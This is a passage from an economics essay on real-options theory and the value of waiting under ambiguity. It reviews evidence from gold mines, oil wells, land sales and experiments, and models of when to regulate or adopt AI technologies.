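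Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition on the set of probabilities, called rectangularity, that removes the conflict. The set must contain every combination of a probability allowed for the next move with any of the probabilities allowed for later moves. In Riedel's example, the owner would have to add the case where an upward move has a chance of two thirds after a rise and one third after a fall. Holding to the end is then worth only 2 when judged in advance as well, so selling now is best whether she plans ahead or reasons backwards. But she had ruled out the added case because its moves are not independent, so rectangularity makes her consistent by changing her beliefs.

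Riedel proves that, with such a set, the owner can reason backwards as usual, and she stops exactly when someone who believed only the worst probability in the set would. An outsider who watched her handle one such problem could not tell whether she was averse to ambiguity or just pessimistic.

For investments whose value changes continuously, Zengjing Chen and Epstein introduced a rectangular set called κ-ignorance. The firm has a best estimate, μ, of a project's growth rate but thinks the true rate may be anywhere from μ − κσ to μ + κσ, where σ is the volatility and κ measures the ambiguity. The true rate may also vary over time within that range. The same events are impossible under every probability distribution in the set, which implies that the volatility is also the same under each. If the firm gains from higher project profits, the worst case is growth of μ − κσ, so Nishimura and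 Ozaki can use the standard formula for the investment threshold with that lower rate.

### Why the project's lifetime matters

The project again costs 100, with an interest rate of 4% and an estimated growth rate of zero. The table uses Nishimura and Ozaki's formula and its extension to projects that end after a fixed time, from Trojanowska and Kort's *The Worst Case for Real Options* (2010).

| | Project value needed to invest | Yearly profit needed, project lasts forever | Yearly profit needed, project lasts ten years |
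|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility 20%, no ambiguity | 200 | 8.0 | 24.3 |
| Volatility 40%, no ambiguity | 373 | 14.9 | 45.3 |
| Volatility 20%, growth may be as low as −2% | 158 | 9.5 | 21.0 |
| Volatility 20%, growth may be as low as −4% | 139 | 11.1 | 20.2 |

Higher volatility raises every threshold. Ambiguity lowers the project value a firm requires before investing, because a firm that expects slower growth has less reason to wait. But ambiguity also makes the firm value the same current profit less. Profits that start at 8 a year and continue forever are worth 200 if growth is zero and only 133 if they shrink by 2% a year. For a project that lasts forever, this second effect is larger, so the firm waits for a higher profit. Ambiguity also reduces the value of the option to invest. With a yearly profit of 6, the option is worth 56 without ambiguity and 17 if growth may be as low as −2%.

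For a ten-year project, moderate ambiguity has the opposite effect and makes the firm invest at a lower profit. Most of the project's income arrives before slower growth makes much difference, so allowing for growth of −2% reduces its value by about 9%, compared with a third for the permanent project. The option to invest has no expiry date in this model, so slower growth still reduces the benefit of waiting. With enough ambiguity, the required profit rises again, to about 22.1 if growth may be as low as −10%.

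Trojanowska and Kort also calculate how likely the firm is to invest within a given time. They find that ambiguity can make investment more likely in the short run but makes it less likely in the long run. However, they calculate these probabilities using the worst-case growth rate. If profits actually grow at the firm's best estimate, a lower threshold makes investment more likely over any period.

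The discount rate may also be ambiguous. Thijssen (2011), in *Incomplete markets, ambiguity, and irreversible investment*, considers projects whose value no traded asset tracks and treats the missing market as a source of ambiguity about the right discount factor. A larger set of possible discount factors delays investment, but making the market more complete can either delay or hasten it. *Risk Measures under Paired-Ambiguity* (2026) allows for ambiguity about both the discount rate and the model, using a rectangular set so that the two can vary independently. If the payoff at each date is already known, the rule is to stop when the worst-case discounted payoff is highest. In the original valley example, waiting is better only if a unit next period is worth more than half a unit today, so a maxmin owner who thinks it may be worth less than half should develop now.

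These models leave out learning, which matters for quasi-option value. The band around the growth rate never narrows, so a firm that has watched its profits for thirty years knows no more about their growth rate than it did at the start. Trojanowska and Kort say that they exclude learning for technical reasons. In *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025), the firm doesn't know the growth rate of profits but learns about it while waiting, and decides when to invest based on its current profit and current belief. However, the firm must begin with a probability for each possible growth rate. Neither approach covers a firm that begins with only a range of growth rates and narrows it by watching its profits.

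### When free information does harm

The 1974 argument assumed that news cannot make an owner worse off, because she can always ignore it. Under ambiguity, she may not be able to trust herself to ignore it, so news could make her worse off.

Suppose someone facing Ellsberg's urn must choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". She prefers the first, which is worth 6.7. Before she chooses, somebody offers to tell her for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, either bet wins. If it isn't, black has a chance of at least one third while red may have none, so she will choose "black or yellow". Accepting the information therefore commits her in effect to that bet, which is worth only 3.3 to her before she is told, so she would pay to avoid being told.

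The same can happen in the valley. Suppose the owner knows that the untouched valley has a 75% chance of being worth 10 next period, and that developed land yields 6 a period as before. Without any news she would keep the valley next period, so waiting is worth 5 + 7.5 = 12.5, more than the 12 from developing now. Now suppose a free survey will arrive before she chooses again. It is equally likely to come out positive or negative, but nobody knows how its result relates to the plant's usefulness, or even whether a positive result is a good sign. After either result, the chance that the valley is valuable could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The maxmin rule then values the untouched valley at 5, less than the 6 from developed land, so she will develop it whatever the survey finds.

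If the survey is coming, waiting is therefore worth only 5 + 6 = 11, so she should develop today. The quasi-option value is 11 − 12.5 = −1.5. The prospect of information has led her to take an irreversible step she would otherwise have postponed. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument rules this out when the probabilities are known.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard such behaviour as absurd and think it discredits the claim that Ellsberg's choices are rational. In another of their examples, someone can pay in advance for a prize that she wins if the ball is yellow, and then hears whether it is yellow before betting on black or red. Her best plan is to bet on black if she hasn't paid and on red if she has. To carry out her plan after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, she must choose between black and red according to whether she paid earlier, although that payment no longer affects what either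 bet pays.

They suggest that people bring to the urn a habit of avoiding bets with unknown odds, which makes sense when an opponent may have rigged the odds. This explanation seems plausible for the urn, and it weakens the case for using the maxmin rule on forests, because no opponent chooses whether a plant will be useful.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the person who refuses information is making a reasonable trade. Information is still valuable to her, but so is being committed to a plan, and in these examples she can't have both. Siniscalchi explains that a theory of ambiguity has to give up something:

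- It can restrict the kinds of ambiguity it allows, as Epstein and Schneider do with rectangular sets.
- It can let past choices and missed payoffs influence what someone does now, which leads to the problem with money already spent.
- It can accept that people's later preferences will conflict with their earlier plans, and assume that they foresee this. Siniscalchi favours this approach.

*General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) studies which stopping times a person with such conflicting preferences can actually reach. A stopping time is reachable if, at every earlier moment, she prefers stopping at some later date, up to that time, to stopping at once. Hill (2020), by contrast, argues that economists have formulated consistency over time wrongly and that a better formulation removes the conflict.

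Siniscalchi's reply shows that the owner's choices are coherent, but it also implies that she would pay to give up an option, which is odd for a theory about keeping options open. With the survey on its way, she would pay up to 0.5 for a covenant that forbade her to develop the valley, because it would give her 12.5 instead of 12. If a real park manager asked to cancel a free survey on these grounds, the decision rule would more likely be at fault than the survey.

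### What survives of the 1974 argument

Complete information can't do this kind of harm. An owner who learns exactly what the valley is worth before choosing gets at least as much in every state of the world as she would by choosing without knowing. Her average payoff is therefore at least as high under every probability in her set, including the worst one. So the quasi-option value of complete information is never negative under the maxmin rule, and expecting such information never makes immediate, total development more attractive.

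However, it may be worth very little. In the original valley, the quasi-option value is four times the lowest probability the owner considers, as long as that probability is at most 0.6. The value is 2 if she is sure the probability is 0.5, 0.8 if it may be as low as 0.2, and zero if it may be zero.

When news leaves some ambiguity, the result holds if the owner can bind herself to a plan, since she can then choose to ignore the news. It also holds if her set of probabilities is rectangular. In the survey example, a rectangular set would have to include the case where the valley has only a 50% chance of being valuable after either result. This would remove the conflict, but she could no longer be sure of the overall 75% chance, which was the one thing she knew about the plant. Waiting would be worth 11 with or without the survey, so the quasi-option value would be zero instead of negative.

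The 1974 papers compared an owner who will learn with one who won't, and did not claim that an owner who knows less about the odds should be slower to act. Under the maxmin rule, whether she should wait longer depends on which plan is exposed to the unknown odds and how bad those odds might be. An owner who says she has no idea how likely the plant is to be useful still has to decide whether the chance could be below one quarter, which may be no easier than estimating the chance itself.

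## Do people, firms and governments wait when they should?

It is hard to tell whether owners follow the theory on when to wait, because researchers can see when a firm builds or closes something but not what the firm expected to learn. A firm that delays because it cannot borrow, or because its managers dislike change, looks much like one that is waiting for information.

### Gold mines

A mining company can close a mine when the price of its metal falls and reopen it when the price recovers. Both steps cost money, so in a 1985 model by Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz, the owner closes the mine at one price and reopens it only at a higher one, much like the firm in Davis and Cairns's model. The more volatile the metal's price, the further apart these two thresholds should be.

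In *When are real options exercised*, Moel and Tufano (1999) tested this model on 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997. They used company announcements and press reports to work out when and why each mine closed, and counted 86 closures that companies attributed to the low gold price. Gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. In average conditions, a mine that was open one year had a 91.5% chance of being open the next, compared with 16% for a closed mine.

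This fits the model, but plain inertia would also explain it. Moel and Tufano accept that any reluctance to close a mine can be described as a cost of closing it. Some "closed" mines may also have had no prospect of reopening, because an American company apparently has to clean up a mine once it declares it abandoned, and so has a reason to call it closed instead. But the results hardly changed when Moel and Tufano removed 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years.

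Volatility provides a better test, because a firm that simply recalculated its NPV every year would ignore it and inertia has no obvious reason to depend on it. Open mines were more likely to stay open when the gold price was more volatile, as the model predicts, but the effect was small: a rise of one standard deviation in volatility increased the probability of staying open from 91.5% to 94%. For closed mines, the effect was in the predicted direction but could easily have been chance. All the mines also faced the same gold price, so the evidence on volatility comes from one ten-year history and is weaker than a sample of 285 mines suggests.

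Moel and Tufano also used the data up to 1996 to predict which mines would be open in 1997. The model was right for 91% of mines, compared with 72% for assuming that nothing would change, but the difference was not statistically significant. Versions of the model without volatility predicted substantially worse.

The theory treats each mine separately, but companies apparently did not. They were more likely to keep a mine open if their other mines had low costs. If the other mines' costs were one standard deviation above average, an open mine's chance of staying open fell from 96.2% to 92.6%. Companies with only one mine were quicker to close it. The costs of mines in other states mattered about as much as those of nearby mines, which suggests that shared processing plants don't explain the pattern. Moel and Tufano suspect that it reflects how companies allocate money internally. We would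 also expect this pattern if some companies with a single mine could not borrow enough to get through a bad year, even when staying open was worth more than closing.

### Oil and gas wells

Oil drilling allows a sharper test, because the prices of financial options on oil reveal how much volatility traders expect in the oil price. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg 2014) compared this measure with drilling in Texas. Companies drilled less when expected volatility rose, and the size of the response was consistent with the theory. Kellogg also found that ignoring changes in volatility would cost a company an economically significant amount. Expected volatility explained drilling better than measures based on past prices did, which suggests that companies were looking ahead.

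Drilling responds to volatility by about the amount the theory predicts, which is probably the best evidence that firms wait for the reason the theory gives. Inertia might slow drilling, but it would not explain the size of this response. Tighter credit is harder to rule out, since banks may also lend less to oil companies when prices look unstable. Weekly counts since 2012 also show fewer US drilling rigs at work when option prices imply more volatility.

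Kellogg studied fields with a single operator, so the companies had no neighbours in the same field to watch. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, examined natural gas wells in North American shale fields, where companies do have neighbours, and found that a company was much more likely to drill when its peers did. Peers' decisions explained the timing of drilling just as well as volatility did. To separate peers' influence from local conditions that affect every company, they used local changes in peers' projects that had outside causes. A company that follows its peers may be learning from their wells or merely copying them, and only learning would be a good reason to have waited.

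### Copper mines and building plots

Two studies of copper mines disagree about the effect of uncertainty. One of them, *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, calculated the copper price at which Canadian mines should have added capacity and compared it with what they did. The theory explained both the timing and the size of the investments well, even when the study assumed that copper prices drift back towards an average. An earlier version also rejected the ordinary net present value (NPV) rule. That rejection alone doesn't show that the mines were waiting to learn, because a company whose bank insisted on a safety margin would also have invested later than under the NPV rule. The theory's good fit is stronger evidence, because it is harder to see why a bank's margin would match the one in the theory.

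Slade (2018), by contrast, found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment in copper mines and lowered the price at which many of them went ahead. This can happen when a mine takes years to build and its owner can abandon it partway, because the first payment then buys an option to finish the mine, and more uncertainty makes that option more valuable. Suppose starting a mine costs 10 now and finishing it costs another 90 next year, when the owner will know what it is worth. Suppose also that anyone who waits until next year to start will miss the high price. If the finished mine will be worth either 110 or 90, with even odds, starting now is worth ½ × 20 − 10 = 0. If it will be worth either 130 or 70, the owner gains 40 in the good case and abandons the mine in the bad one, so starting now is worth ½ × 40 − 10 = 10.

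The result need not contradict real-options theory, but it shows that "uncertainty delays investment" is too simple a summary. It also makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can be consistent with either a delay or an early start. A researcher has to know how long the mine takes to build and what its owner can recover before treating either one as evidence against the theory.

Land should sell for more if the buyer can wait to build than if the buyer must build at once. Laura Quigg tested this in *Empirical Testing of Real Option-Pricing Models* (1993) with about 2,700 land sales in Seattle, and found an average premium of 6%. The figure is approximate because it includes any error in estimating what a building on the plot would be worth. It suggests that buyers pay for the chance to wait, but it isn't evidence that they then wait for the right length of time.

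In later work on Seattle, Christopher Cunningham found that when uncertainty about house prices rose by one standard deviation, the probability that an owner would develop a plot fell by 11% and the price of vacant land rose by 1.6%. An increase in the value of waiting explains both changes, whereas a shortage of credit could explain the fall in building but should make land cheaper.

### In the laboratory

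In an experiment, researchers know what participants have been told and which choice is best. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, tested Henry's 1974 result directly. Participants chose a portfolio that determined how much freedom they would have in a later investment decision. Those who expected more information before the later decision chose less irreversible portfolios, as Henry predicted.

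People may respond in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009), 69 participants each played 80 rounds in which they decided when to pay a fixed cost to take an opportunity. Its value moved randomly, much like that of the projects in McDonald and Siegel's model, and it could disappear at any moment. As in that model, the best rule was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain margin. When the required margin was low, participants invested close to the best point on average. When it was higher, they invested too early, although they waited longer in the versions where they should have. By the last 20 rounds, they were close to the best rule.

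A working paper version of *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* reports that participants responded too little to changes in volatility and in the chance of losing the opportunity. They did learn from their mistakes. After investing too early, they reliably waited longer the next time. Missing an opportunity by waiting had a larger effect on average, but the effect varied widely from person to person. Someone who had just missed an opportunity might therefore rush the next one.

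Firms and governments seldom get this much practice. A drilling company does make the same kind of decision many times, which may be why the oil data fit the theory so well. A minister decides whether to build a particular dam only once, and may never learn what waiting would have revealed.

Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) found a related mistake when people could choose immediately or wait for more information. Participants gathered too much information when it was costly and too little when it was cheap, and lost 10–25% of what they could have earned, though they improved with experience. People therefore seem to adjust too little to the cost of waiting, rather than being too hasty or too cautious in general.

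### Waiting when the odds are unknown

Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, ran an experiment in which some participants did not know the odds. Students at Tilburg University watched the value of a project grow from €9.80 by about 3% a second, and could pay €10 at any time to take it. The opportunity had either a 5% or a 10% chance of vanishing each second, and these participants were not told which. The longer it lasted, the more likely it was that the lower rate applied. For someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely, the probability of the lower one would have risen to about three quarters by the time the project's value had doubled.

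| Chance of vanishing each second | Best value at which to invest, if indifferent to risk | Best value, if moderately risk-averse | Average in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 10%, even odds | €19.32 | €13.94 | €13.61 |
| 4% or 11%, even odds | €30.53 | €15.68 | €15.48 |
| 5% or 10%, odds unknown | €14.29 | €12.19 | €15.14 |

The predictions in the last row assume that students follow the maxmin rule. Students with no information about the odds would then act as though the opportunity has a 10% chance of vanishing, and so would invest earlier than students who know the odds are even. The averages in the last column correct for the rounds, about half, in which the opportunity vanished before the student invested.

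Students waited longer when the two possible rates were further apart. The theory predicts this, because surviving for a given time is then more informative. But they also waited longer when they did not know the odds, the opposite of what the maxmin rule predicts. In a milder version, another group knew only that the probability of facing the higher rate was between 20% and 80%. This group waited slightly longer than students with even odds, but the difference might have been due to chance.

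Della Seta and colleagues suggest that the dislike of unknown odds in simple bets may not carry over to more complicated decisions, or that people learn differently when they start without definite odds. Their result conflicts with Izhakian and Yermack's finding that executives tended to exercise share options early when ambiguity was higher. The executives had far more money at stake, but the experimenters controlled the ambiguity the students faced, whereas Izhakian and Yermack had to estimate it. Because the evidence is divided, it would be unwise to rely on the maxmin rule to predict how long anyone will wait.

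The close match in the first two rows also depends on assuming that the students were moderately risk-averse. If they were indifferent to risk, they invested far too early, as many of Oprea and colleagues' participants did at first. We cannot tell from the averages alone whether they were risk-averse or indifferent to risk.

All these participants acted alone. Participants face a different problem in experiments where a rival can take the opportunity first, because what they lose by waiting depends on what the rival does.

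### What official guidance recommends

Governments could correct for such mistakes by requiring their analysts to compare acting now with acting later. The OECD chapter endorses that comparison and, like Fisher and Hanemann, warns against counting quasi-option value as a separate benefit.

The chapter found few estimates of how large quasi-option value is in practice. In one, Erwin Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's forests justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than how benefits to the rest of the world were counted and how fast the forests would gain value as they became scarcer. That agrees with the small quasi-option value in the Khao Yai study. If an appraisal leaves out a large known benefit, adding it should probably come before estimating quasi-option value.

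Surveys suggest that the public also values the chance to learn. Jay Corrigan, Catherine Kling and Jinhua Zhao asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Their answers implied that committing immediately, instead of taking another year to learn about the improvement, had a cost equal to more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for it. This seems high for one year's information about a lake, and some respondents may simply have been reluctant to commit money.

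The UK Treasury's supplementary Green Book guidance on climate change recommends real-options analysis and illustrates it with a flood wall that engineers can raise later. Suppose, using invented figures, that a high wall costs 100 now. An ordinary low wall costs 60, but there is an even chance that the sea will rise far enough for the government to have to replace it with a high one for 100, so its expected cost is 110. A low wall with stronger foundations costs 70 and can be raised for 50 if necessary, so its expected cost is 95. The government should pay the extra 10 for the stronger foundations, even though there is an even chance it will never need them. Here, keeping the option open means building something now, because leaving the town unprotected while waiting for evidence might be disastrous.

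Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 instructions for analysing new regulations, tells US agencies that delay has a benefit if it will reduce uncertainty and some of the costs of acting are irreversible. Agencies must also analyse the burdens of delay, including harm to health, safety and the environment. The Biden administration replaced the circular in 2023, and the Trump administration restored it in 2025.

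### Offshore oil

The US Interior Department sells companies the right to look for oil under federal waters, under a programme it draws up every five years. Michael Livermore argued in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (2013) that the department was selling leases too early. It compared the expected benefits of leasing an area with the costs, but did not properly account for the option of leasing the area later, when people would know more about oil prices, drilling technology and environmental damage.

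Suppose an oil deposit would bring its producer a profit of 100, and drilling would do environmental damage of either 40 or 140, with even odds. The average damage is 90, so leasing now has an NPV of 10. The oil will still be there later, so if the government can first find out how large the damage would be, it will lease only if the damage is 40. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 60 = 30 before discounting.

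Kellogg's drillers responded to uncertainty about the price of oil about as much as they should, but that doesn't mean companies will wait to learn about environmental damage. The price of oil affects their own profits. A company that does not pay for the damage expects 100 whatever the damage turns out to be, so it gains nothing by waiting to find out. Leases also expire, usually after five to ten years if the company has not found oil. When the government sells a lease, it therefore passes a decision that it could have delayed as long as it liked to a company with a deadline.

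In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), an environmental group challenged the leasing programme for 2012 to 2017, arguing in part that the Interior Department had failed to quantify the value of waiting. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that delay has a real economic benefit, because new technology and information may arrive, but it upheld the programme. The judges considered Interior's written discussion of the issue sufficient because methods for calculating a figure were not yet well enough established. They left open the possibility that ignoring an established method would be irrational.

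In its programme for 2017 to 2022, Interior discussed option value again, still mostly in words. It did calculate "hurdle prices", the oil prices below which delaying exploration of an area's largest likely field would be worth more than starting at once. This real-options calculation deals mainly with uncertainty about the price of oil, which companies already have a reason to consider. It captures little of what the public might gain from learning more about spills or damage to wildlife.

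Politics has since changed the pace of leasing much more than option value has. In 2023 Interior approved a programme with only three sales, all in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2025 Congress passed a budget law that requires at least 30 sales there by 2040. Interior can still learn more about the Gulf before each sale, but it can no longer respond by holding fewer than 30.

### Is regulation worth postponing?

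A law can also be treated as an irreversible investment. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies this argument to AI bills. Rinehart thinks the gap between legislation and the technology, which worries many people, is often a reason to wait, because regulators who wait can still use their authority once they understand the problem, whereas legislators who act too early may get the problem wrong.

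Rinehart argues that AI would still be regulated while lawmakers wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already relate to it, and points to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. He accepts that companies dislike uncertainty about future rules and often ask for legislation to end it, but thinks badly designed state laws could leave everyone worse off.

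Whether he is right depends on how easily people can undo the harm and repeal the law. Suppose a technology is equally likely to do harm of 10 or 0 a period, and a law that prevents all the harm costs 4 a period. Legislators will learn before the second period whether the technology is harmful, whatever they do now. The table gives the expected cost of each plan over two periods.

| Plan | Expected cost |
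|---|---|
| Pass a permanent law now | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Wait, if a later law would end the harm | 5 + ½(4) = 7 |
| Wait, if this period's harm continues regardless | 5 + ½(10 + 4) = 12 |
| Pass a law now that can lapse next period at no cost | 4 + ½(4) = 6 |

If the law is permanent and the harm ends once legislators act, Rinehart is right, because the loss is 7 if they wait and 8 if they pass the law now. If the law is permanent but the harm already done continues into the next period, the loss from waiting is 12, and they should pass the law now. If the law can lapse, passing it now is best whether or not the earlier harm continues.

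Some harms from AI resemble the second row. If hiring software wrongly rejects applicants, the employer can change the software and a court can award the applicants compensation, though it rarely covers their whole loss. Other harms resemble the third row. Nobody can reverse a death, or recall a powerful model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after people around the world have downloaded them. In these cases, the chance to learn more is a weak reason to delay a law, since the information may arrive too late for any law to help.

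Rinehart anticipates the objection that the risks are too high to wait. He replies that strong regulatory tools already exist, that speculative risks call for federal rather than hurried state law, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But detection can replace prevention only if the warning comes early enough for someone to act on it. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law needs at least two years' warning, unless an agency already has the power to intervene.

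The temporary law in the last row can also cause lasting losses. If it lapses, companies cannot recover what they spent on complying, and products they abandoned because of it may never appear. In the example, these losses arise only if the law lapses, which happens half the time. If they exceed 2, waiting is better than a temporary law in the case where a later law would end the harm. If the harm would continue despite a later law, waiting is worse however large the losses are, because legislators could keep the temporary law in force at a total cost of 8 instead of 12.

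Rinehart also assumes that legislators who wait will still be able to act later. David Collingridge questioned this assumption in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change but hard to see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and their customers may depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. If waiting raised the cost of the later law from 4 to more than 6 a period, waiting would cost more than passing a permanent law now, which costs 8, even if the harm were entirely reversible.

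## Does the information come from waiting or from acting?

In the valley, the owner gets news about the plant next period whatever she does, which is called learning by waiting. In learning by doing, information arrives only when someone takes the step in question, at some scale. If the owner can learn only by doing, she learns nothing by leaving the valley alone, and Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument for waiting no longer applies.

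### A pilot in the valley

Suppose botanists can reach the plant only by a road that comes with development. The owner irreversibly develops a share *x* of the valley this period and learns the truth before the next. This period she gets 6*x* + 5(1 − *x*), or 5 + *x*. Next period she gets 10 − 4*x* if the plant is useful, because she keeps the remaining land, and 6 if it isn't, because she develops the rest. Her expected total is

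5 + *x* + ½(10 − 4*x*) + ½(6) = 13 − *x*.

A pilot on a tenth of the valley is therefore worth 12.9. Developing everything is worth 12, and leaving the valley alone for a period is worth 11, because waiting brings no information. An owner who could not run a pilot should develop the whole valley at once.

The formula suggests making the pilot as small as possible, but a very small pilot may reveal nothing. Suppose the pilot reveals the truth with probability *s*, and the owner develops the rest of the land if it doesn't. The pilot is then worth 11 + *x* + 2*s*(1 − *x*). A pilot on a tenth of the land beats full development only if *s* is more than one half. If *s* equals *x*, the share developed, the best pilot covers three quarters of the valley and is worth 12.125. Learning by doing can therefore justify anything from a small trial to nearly full development, depending on how much a small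 trial can reveal.

### When time brings the news

Two economic models of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions largely because they assume different things about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning by waiting. Each sector of their economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability at that point, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely ever to occur, and the timing of any disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology.

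A sector should adopt once

this year's gain > hazard rate × chance of getting stuck × loss if stuck.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The rule for adopting is essentially Bernanke's rule for when to invest, and again only possible bad news affects today's decision. The prospect of more quiet years does not, although the quiet years themselves lead more sectors to adopt later.

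In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula gives these waiting times.

| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
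|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | 18 years | 9 years |
| Half of sectors have adopted | 35 years | 48 years |
| All sectors have adopted | 43 years | 59 years |

If every sector could switch back after a disaster, all of them would adopt immediately. If the hazard rate stayed at its initial 1% a year no matter how long passed without a disaster, 30% of sectors would never adopt the slower-improving technology and 90% would never adopt the faster-improving one.

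Both versions of the new technology start level with the old one. The faster-improving version pulls ahead more quickly, so the first sectors adopt it earlier, but it takes longer to spread. A sector that gets stuck suffers losses that grow with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that grows by 2.6% has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, and one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times the first year's loss. The adoption dates are therefore very sensitive to the gap between the growth rate and the discount rate, which nobody knows to within a percentage point. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

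Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. If a firm bears the square root of the damage to society, all sectors have adopted after about 31 or 40 years instead of 43 or 59. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this with a regulatory sandbox, which lets less dangerous sectors choose freely and bars the others from adopting until a set date.

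They argue that society can learn by waiting because people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. But they accept that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### When harm shows only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that the information comes from using the technology. In each of the model's two periods, the technology brings a benefit of 1 if everyone uses it. With probability *p* it is harmful and also does damage, set here at 3 if everyone uses it. Both benefit and damage are proportional to the share of people using it. If the technology is harmful and a share *x* adopts it now, the chance of discovering the harm before the next period is also *x*. The discount factor is 0.9, so a benefit of 1 next period is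 worth 0.9 today.

If people can abandon the technology, full adoption now is worth

(1 − 3*p*) + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 1.9 − 3.9*p*,

because everyone will know next period whether to continue. This is positive while *p* is below about 0.49. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only below one third. At *p* = 0.4, society loses 0.2 on average in the first period and gains 0.54 from being able to continue only if the technology is safe.

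If nobody who adopts can go back, the value of adopting a share *x* now, and extending it to everyone next period unless harm appears, is

*x*(1 − 3*p*) + 0.9[(1 − *p*) − 2*p*(1 − *x*) − 2*px*²].

The terms in square brackets cover next period. A safe technology yields 1, a harmful one that nobody has found out yields −2, and a harmful one that people have found out yields −2 for each of the early adopters, who are stuck with it. The best share is (1 − 1.2*p*)/(3.6*p*). Everyone should adopt now if *p* is below about 0.21. Above that, the best share falls, reaching about 41% when *p* is 0.375, and beyond that point nobody should adopt. (The January 2024 draft prints formulas that would put the reversible threshold at 0.90 and the upper irreversible one at 0.42, but neither matches its own objective function.)

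When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing therefore makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist bolder. At *p* = 0.3, everyone would adopt without learning, but only 59% should adopt when they can learn by doing. At *p* = 0.35, nobody would adopt without learning, but 46% should with it.

Gans calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning". Suppose that *p* is 0.3, adoption is irreversible, and a laboratory can detect half of all harmful technologies within one period. Waiting for its result is worth 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the best partial adoption and 0.19 for full adoption, so an unreliable laboratory can be better than a large real-world trial. If no laboratory can find the harm, pausing produces no information. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that in that case there is no alternative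 to pressing ahead, except for someone who is already very worried.

### How sensitive is the trial?

Gans's case for rapid adoption depends on the assumption that a trial on a tenth of the population would reveal that a technology is harmful only a tenth of the time. We can change that assumption and keep the rest of his model.

| How a harmful technology is found out | Best adoption now, if reversible | Best adoption now, if irreversible |
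|---|---|---|
| With a chance equal to the share adopting | Full up to *p* = 0.49, then none | Full up to 0.21, partial up to 0.375, then none |
| For certain, once a tenth adopt | Full up to 0.33, a tenth up to 0.83, then none | Full up to 0.21, a tenth up to 0.72, then none |
| For certain, once four fifths adopt | Full up to 0.33, four fifths up to 0.52, then none | Full up to 0.21, four fifths up to 0.36, then none |

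If a trial on a tenth of the population is enough to reveal the harm, it is worth running even when the technology is more likely than not to be harmful. The trial replaces full adoption for much of the range where Gans would speed up adoption. If it takes four fifths of the population to reveal the harm and nobody can go back, learning by doing raises the highest acceptable chance of harm only from 0.33 to 0.36.

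Gans's commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) argues for more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that small trials reveal more than they do in his model.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how many people a trial should include. In their model, the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first few users and then levels off, so some testing is always worthwhile if a full release looks too risky and the developer can withdraw the product. An unregulated developer tests on too many people because outsiders bear much of the harm from the test. Taxing the harm would not fully solve this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax, and if the government adjusted the tax for optimism, developers would pretend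 to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator either approve immediate release or require a trial of a set size, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. They say that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about its risks. They now point to the AI company Anthropic, which gave only limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

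### A speed limit that moves

People often need both use and time to discover a harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. It learns as the scale grows and as time passes, and some side effects become visible only after enough of both. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it either bears less of the harm or gains more from success than society does.

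They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date that the regulator revises as she learns. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far she would scale the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information.

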